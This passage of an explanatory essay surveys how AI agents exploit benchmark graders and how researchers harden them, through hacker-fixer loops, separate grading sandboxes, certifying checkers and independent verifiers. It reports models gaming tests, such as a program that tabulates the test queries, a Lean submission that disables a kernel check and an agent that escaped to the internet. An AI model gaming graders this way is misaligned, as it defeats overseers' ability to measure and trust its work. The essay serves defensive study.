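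Adding a test is the simplest repair, but AI-written tests are often wrong. Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits and ran each test on the official fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the official fix, so they would have rejected a correct solution. One test wrongly required a function that encodes special characters to decode them.

Asking another model whether a repair worked did not solve the problem. In one run, an AI judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

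Rajan therefore kept a test only if the official fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it. Under this rule, the system produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes it confirmed in the SWE-agent-LM data. Each test blocks a particular wrong fix, so other wrong fixes may still pass.

Even a large manual repair can leave many gaps. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then used Sonnet 5.5 to attack a sample of 100 tasks from the new version. The model tried each task once without seeing the tests and once after reading them, and it found exploits for 23. One passing program was essentially a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. Rajan gives no comparable rate for the old version, so we can't tell how much the repair helped.

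The same attack succeeded less often on other recent benchmarks. It worked on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests agents on the command line. One of the Terminal-Bench exploits was a Lean proof that passed because the submitted code turned off the kernel's check. Comparator's separate check is designed to stop this kind of trick.

Attacks can also miss flaws that a simpler method finds. On a set of scientific tasks, an agent with an hour for each attempt failed to cheat on any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then damaged correct answers in known ways and submitted them to the graders of 40 tasks. Five graders accepted answers that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest values in a table, so it accepted a table whose key results were not numbers.

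### Patching and searching again

A repaired grader may stop the old exploit and still fail against a new one. Wang and colleagues tested this after BenchJack audited ten agent benchmarks. They had a coding agent patch each benchmark, using the exploits and the list of flaws. The original exploits then failed almost everywhere. But when BenchJack searched the patched benchmarks again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of them, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

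The four that improved already separated the agent from the grader fairly well and read the agent's output in a fixed format. In some of the others, the agent and the grader ran in the same process, and a patch could not separate them. Wang and colleagues say such flaws are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone".

The researchers repeated the search and the repairs three times on the four better benchmarks. The share of hackable tasks fell from nearly 100% to below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no more flaws in those two, but a stronger searcher might.

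*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with three participants. A hacker model looks for an exploit, and a fixer model changes the grader to block it. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes. The hacker may read the grader's code, which a model being tested ordinarily cannot, so that a weaker model can find flaws that a stronger one might find without the code.

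They ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then tested the repaired graders with attacks from stronger models. KernelBench tasks require writing fast GPU programs, and all the tasks in this experiment share one grader. The Terminal Bench experiment covered 77 tasks.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: published exploits, carried out by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks | 76% | 0% |
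| KernelBench: Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench: published exploits, carried out by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench: Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench: honest attempts that passed | 76% | 65% |

The researchers generated the KernelBench attacks once and replayed them against each version of the grader, so the zeros show only that those attacks stopped working. The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended.

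The final KernelBench grader also rejected every honest solution from the two stronger models. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single stored solution, which did not use the standard method recommended in the task instructions. When the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits, the stored solution still passed. In a later round, the fixer tried a solution that used the standard method, found that it failed, and narrowed the block. The grader then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest attempts but only 22% of Opus's. The next rounds undid this correction by copying the broad block back in from other tasks. After the researchers had the fixer relax two of the defences, the grader accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Opus's, and the attacks still failed.

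On Terminal Bench the solver was a real model, but the repaired graders still rejected honest work more often. One task was to repair a faulty statistical program. The fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference. The test blocked a fake result but also rejected legitimate solutions that used a slightly different formula.

### Grading outside the submitter's environment

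A grader is harder to tamper with if it runs somewhere the agent cannot reach. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) isolate the grader before starting the repair loop. When the agent finishes, their system copies only the expected files into a new sandbox, where a clean copy of the grader checks them. The loop then looks for any remaining flaws.

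They tested 102 Terminal Bench tasks, using the small model GPT-5.6 Luna for the repairs and stronger models for the attacks. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

| Share of attempts that passed | Original grader | Separate sandbox | Separate sandbox and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own attacks | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with hints from published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks after reading the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
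| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation alone stopped more than half of the otherwise successful attacks by a model that couldn't see the grader's code, without reducing the honest pass rate. It made almost no difference to a model that had read the code. Such a model doesn't need to tamper with anything if it can write an answer that satisfies the checks, like the function that covered only two leap years.

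In one task, the system originally copied the project's whole folder, including its tests, so an agent could submit altered tests along with its program. The loop changed the rule to copy only the file that the agent had to repair.

Repeated searching also worked better than one large repair. Zeng and colleagues tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task and repairing the grader once. After that repair, at least 72.5% of the attacks by an Opus 5 that had read the code still worked. The version with that lowest rate also passed only 83.0% of honest attempts.

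A new search can therefore defeat the repaired graders, especially if the searcher can read their code. Keeping the code private helps, but a model in training gets a score after every attempt and may gradually learn what the grader checks. The 12.1% comes from attacks by a model that researchers told to cheat, so it does not predict how often an exploit would appear in ordinary training, though 1% was enough in the example at the start of this section.

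Some tasks cannot have a reliable grader in their current form. Zhong and colleagues describe one that requires an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container where the grader runs, this looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Adding tests won't help unless the designers give the grader access to the underlying storage.

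## Which design principles still hold

Several defences that withstood a deliberate search for flaws follow advice from the 1970s. In a 1974 article, Jerome Saltzer listed five design principles he saw in the security of Multics, an early operating system that many people could use at once. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial the following year. The tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), names eight principles, at least five of which apply directly to tools that check other people's work.

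### Saltzer and Schroeder's advice

A protection mechanism should be small and simple. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that ordinary use does not reveal security flaws, because ordinary users do not try to get unauthorized access. Finding the flaws requires reading the design line by line, which is practical only if the design is small.

A system should also refuse anything that isn't explicitly permitted. Users soon complain if a designer forgets to permit something harmless, but not if the designer forgets to forbid something harmful. In Lean, a server that searched proofs for the word `sorry` missed a gap, whereas comparator accepts a proof only if every axiom it uses is on a short list.

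The checks should cover every access, including those that look routine. Node.js's file limits fall short because they may not cover functions outside the standard file library. Lean's kernel accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture because it did not check one part of a definition.

A design should not depend on secrecy. Attackers may learn how a mechanism works, so only something small and replaceable, such as a password, should have to stay secret. Graders fit this rule badly, since Claude Opus 5 fooled even repaired graders far more often once it had read their code. Hidden test inputs can serve as the replaceable secret, but each score a model receives in training reveals a little about them.

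Each program and user should have only the access the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this mainly to limit the damage from accidents, so it helps with careless users as well as malicious ones.

### Six principles compared across the tools

The cases in compilers, proof assistants, sandboxes and graders support six more specific rules.

| Principle | Where it helped | Where its absence did harm | What it leaves open |
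|---|---|---|---|
| Check the result, not its producer | Lean's kernels checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was too long for anyone to read | Some benchmarks accepted results that the agent could have altered | Whether the specification is right |
| Keep the trusted core small and, if possible, proved | Random tests found no wrong results from CompCert's verified optimizations | pysandbox relied on more than 126,000 lines of C | Faults in the software and hardware underneath |
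| Let only inert data reach the checker | Comparator's plain export format defeated a malformed proof | Two other checkers loaded the same proof's compiled files and accepted it | Mistakes in the checker's own rules |
| Keep answers and scoring out of the submitter's reach | A separate sandbox cut one model's successful attacks from 70% to 30% | An evolved program deleted the files that held the right answers | Wrong work that satisfies weak tests |
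| Grant the least access needed | OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent that had taken over a virtual machine | A shared package service gave agents another way to the internet | Misuse of whatever access remains |
| Use independent checkers | Nanoda caught every kernel bug that Daniel Selsam found | Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code came from the official kernel | Mistakes that the checkers share |

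These principles vary in strength. A sound checker never accepts a wrong result, so extra attempts do not help a searcher deceive it. A separate sandbox or a smaller set of permissions closes only some routes of attack, so its value depends on which routes remain. A second checker helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first, which is hard to measure.

### Answers that come with evidence

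A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an answer y with a witness w, which is evidence that makes y easy to check (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, *Certifying Algorithms*, 2010). A separate checker accepts y only if w proves that y is right for x, regardless of how the program found y and w.

Suppose nine tennis players each list the people they are willing to play, and their club wants as many pairs on court as possible. A program proposes three: Ana and Fay, Ben and Gus, Cal and Dee. Nine people could make four pairs, so the club wants to know whether the program missed one. With hundreds of players, nobody could try every arrangement.

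The program's witness is that every willing pair either includes Ana or Ben or consists of two people from the trio of Cal, Dee and Eve. Ana and Ben can each play in only one pair, and the trio can supply only one more, so no arrangement has more than three pairs. The club can confirm this by going through the lists once.

The same idea works for any number of players. If n₁ people play the role of Ana and Ben, and the groups like the trio have n₂, n₃ and so on members, then

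number of pairs ≤ n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It is hard to prove that a witness always exists that brings this limit down to the best possible number of pairs. But the club does not need that proof. It only needs to understand why this witness settles this case.

In LEDA, a library of algorithms, the program that solves this problem has 280 lines and its checker has 26. LEDA's developers adopted checkers after an embarrassing mistake. In 1991 they added a program to determine whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing, and tested it on a few networks. Two years later a researcher sent them a drawing, with no crossings, of a network for which the program had reported that this was impossible. The published algorithm was correct, but they needed several days to find the bug in their implementation.

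They then decided that such a program should justify its answers. If a drawing without crossings is possible, the new version describes one. If not, it identifies one of two small patterns that always force a crossing. McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 algorithms that supply some kind of witness, meaning evidence that an answer is correct.

They also warn that the checker needs its own copy of the input, because the program might change the original. They add that a checker for a sorting program has to confirm that the output contains the same items as the input, as well as that they are in order. The grader that accepted an empty list from an evolved sorting program did not check that the items matched.

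A good checker also makes tampering pointless. If someone alters the program and the checker still accepts, the answer is right anyway.

Many tasks have no convenient witness. McConnell and colleagues prove that almost any ordinary program can supply one if it has a formal proof of correctness. The witness consists of the program, the proof and a record of the run. They concede that this method is impractical, since people use certifying algorithms mainly when a formal proof is infeasible. That objection is weaker now that AI agents can write a compression program and prove it correct.

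### Proof-carrying code

In 1996, Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* applied the same principle to programs from strangers. Some programs, such as filters for network traffic, run faster inside the operating-system kernel, where a mistake can damage the rest of the system. Under the paper's method, proof-carrying code, whoever supplies such a program also supplies a formal proof that it is safe.

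*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the process:

1. The person who will run the program publishes a safety policy. It states which operations the program may perform and what must be true when it starts and finishes.
2. The supplier compiles the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the code and the proof together.
3. The recipient's computer goes through the instructions and works out a logical statement which, if true, means that the code is safe. The supplier cannot substitute an easier statement, because the recipient derives it from the code.
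4. A simple proof checker confirms that the proof establishes this statement.
5. The program runs as often as needed, with no further checks to slow it down.

Necula tried this on a short machine-code function that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy allowed the function to read memory only at valid addresses. The supplier stated that at the start of every pass through the loop, one register contains a valid list and another contains a whole number. The proof had to show that this is true when the loop begins, that it remains true after each pass, and that the function therefore ends with a whole number.

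If someone alters the code or the proof, the check will usually fail. If it still passes, the altered code is also safe. A digital signature gives a weaker guarantee because it only identifies who supplied a program, and a trusted supplier can still make mistakes or act maliciously.

But the guarantee covers only the policy, which protects the recipient's memory and doesn't require the sum to be right. A function that returned zero for every list would also pass, because zero is a whole number.

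Some systems check a result instead of trusting whatever produced it. Java's bytecode verifier does this on a small scale when it confirms the types that the compiler recorded. Translation validation applies the same idea to compilers by checking each translation, and proof assistants apply it to mathematics.

### Small checkers, plain data and limited access

All of these methods require trust in the checker instead of the producer. The longest checker in LEDA has 95 lines, so a careful person can read it in an afternoon. Proof kernels are longer, so it is worth proving the kernel itself correct, as with Con-leche. Paulson recommends HOL Light to people who care most about soundness, and calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, the ultimate choice.

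Even a checker that has been proved correct can fail if the submitter's code runs in the same process and changes its memory. De Moura therefore argues that Lean's kernel must reject bad definitions by itself, in a separate process. That separation kept comparator safe from the bug that Patrick Hulin found in July 2026.

A proof exported as plain data cannot open a file or change a score, but a checker can still give the wrong result on it. In the Collatz bug, the false disproof survived this export.

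Moving a grader to another sandbox has the same limit, because a program can still pass weak tests by storing the expected answers.

Access limits fail when someone grants too much access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some tests in which internet access was granted by mistake and others in which it was deliberate. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, to share as little machinery as possible between users, applies to OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which every agent could reach the same package service and therefore a flaw in it.

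### Whether separate programs fail separately

Engineers have long hoped to make software reliable by writing the same program several times. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, and a vote decides between the programs' answers. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

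Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the universities of Virginia and California each to write a program that analyses radar signals and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and not to discuss the project with one another. Twenty-seven programs passed the 200 random tests required to qualify.

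The researchers then ran each of the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a reference program. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

To see whether the failures were related, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same input by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none fails is

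P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The same probabilities give P₁, the chance that exactly one program fails. The chance that at least two fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that at least two should fail on about 127 of the million inputs. At least two actually failed on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

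In one pair of programs, the one from Virginia failed 323 times and the one from California failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect less than one shared failure, but the Californian program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginian one failed.

Several students had made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot to check for 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

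Knight and Leveson tested one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They said that several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but they did not conclude that the method was useless. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misstating what the researchers had done.

### The experiment repeated with AI agents

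Writing N programs used to cost about N times as much as writing one, but AI agents have made extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models. Each model tried to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests.

The new programs also failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain the points if they form a long, thin triangle. This error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

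Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting did not correct the most common shared mistake when two of the three programs had it.

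*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used more varied tasks, with 224 contest problems, 12 models and five programming languages. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs' failures had been unrelated. When one model wrote all five programs, the figure fell to 24%. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model. No combination did better than the best single model.

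The models in that study were mostly small or old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures coincided more often on edge cases, such as the largest input allowed. This matters for a checker because someone who wants to fool it will try edge cases first.

### Two checkers with shared errors

Suppose that a checker wrongly accepts one bad submission in 1,000, and that its owner adds a second checker with the same error rate. A submission now has to pass both. If some share s of each checker's errors fall on submissions that fool both, and the remaining errors are unrelated, the chance that a bad submission passes is approximately

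s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

where p is 1 in 1,000. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of 10,000 bad submissions gets through.

| Share of errors in common | Chance that one bad submission passes both | Chance of a success in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 10% |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 64% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 99% |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | Almost certain |

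Even a small overlap in the checkers' errors removes most of the benefit. If they share one error in ten, the pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if their errors were unrelated, though still only a tenth as often as a single checker. A third checker with the same shared errors would barely help, because those errors would still get past all three.

These figures apply to submissions chosen blindly. But a searcher who can test each checker separately may find an unrelated bug in each and combine them, as happened in the Collatz disproof.

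A majority vote among checkers suits a user who wants the right answer as often as possible. If the submitter may be searching for the checkers' errors, however, every checker should have to accept the work, because a majority vote of three lets the submitter ignore the strictest one. The drawback is that honest work fails if any one checker wrongly rejects it.

Nobody can test two checkers enough to prove that their errors are unrelated at very low error rates. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To show that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, an engineer would have to test them for billions of hours. Designers can still make errors less likely to overlap by using different algorithms, languages and authors.

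### Assumptions that fail under search

Many tools that work well for careless users depend on flaws being rare, but a program that makes enough attempts will find a rare flaw, especially if it gets feedback along the way.

Obscurity keeps a flaw hidden only while few people have the time or skill to look for it. People nearly found the fault in PHP twice before AI-assisted audits turned it into an attack. Models can also easily read source code, bug reports and proofs, any of which may show where a tool is weak. Keeping the code private slows the search, but it also keeps out honest people who might report the flaw.

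Several tools rely on their front end to reject bad input. But an agent can edit an Excel file directly, anyone can write Java bytecode by hand, and the Collatz disproof bypassed Lean's front end. Java's designers handled this correctly from the beginning by having the bytecode checked again on the computer that would run it.

Other tools rely on a person to notice anything suspicious. Agents often have to ask before they take a risky step, but Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. The high approval rate could simply mean that most requests were harmless. Even close attention would not help in some cases, such as when an agent triggered a compiler bug with correct source code.

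### Lost speed and convenience

Stronger checks can be slow. When LEDA's developers first made their network-drawing program justify its answers, its running time grew with the square of the network's size instead of in proportion to it, so a network ten times as large took 100 times as long. They eventually found a faster method. Breitner's attempt to make nanoda justify each step never became fast enough to use.

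With proof-carrying code, by contrast, the program runs at full speed, but the supplier has to produce a proof, which can be difficult and may need a person's help. The supplier only has to do this once, however many times the recipient runs the program.

Inconvenience can also weaken security, so another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that protection should be easy enough to use routinely and correctly. Java's Security Manager could set fine-grained limits, but it was hard to configure and few people used it on servers. A coarser sandbox that an administrator sets up correctly may protect more computers.

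### Why fences against accidents are still useful

Safeguards against accidental errors are still useful, even though they cannot stop an attacker. CRC-32 still catches damaged data, locked cells still protect formulas from stray typing, and TypeScript still finds misspelled names. Replacing them all with security boundaries would be expensive and would not catch more mistakes. A cryptographic hash, for example, takes more computation than a CRC and has no practical benefit over it on a noisy line.

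Safeguards against accidents also help with AI agents, which make plenty of ordinary mistakes. An agent that misreads a folder name will stop when Node.js refuses access, unless it looks for another way in. These safeguards prevent most accidents with little overhead, and the owner can run the whole setup inside a virtual machine to limit the harm when an agent gets past them.

Treating a tool for catching mistakes as a security boundary is dangerous. A type checker is suitable for finding mistakes in a company's own code, but relying on it to contain a stranger's program is risky because the checker's makers never promised that it could do that.

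### Specifications that no checker can validate

A checker can test whether work meets a specification, but not whether the specification says what its owner wanted. The tennis club's witness proves that three is the largest number of pairs on the lists, but it cannot show that Fay forgot to hand in half of her list.

Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives an example from a project that collects proofs about "leftpad", a tiny program that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a chosen length. A critic argued that most or all of the proved versions had bugs. A computer may store one visible symbol, such as an accented letter or an emoji, as several characters, so a program can satisfy a specification that counts stored characters and still misalign text on a screen.

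Several independent checkers would accept that program, because each would use the same definition of length. Two people could write the specification separately and then try to prove that their versions agree. A failed proof might expose something that one of them had overlooked, but if both forgot about emoji, the proof would succeed.
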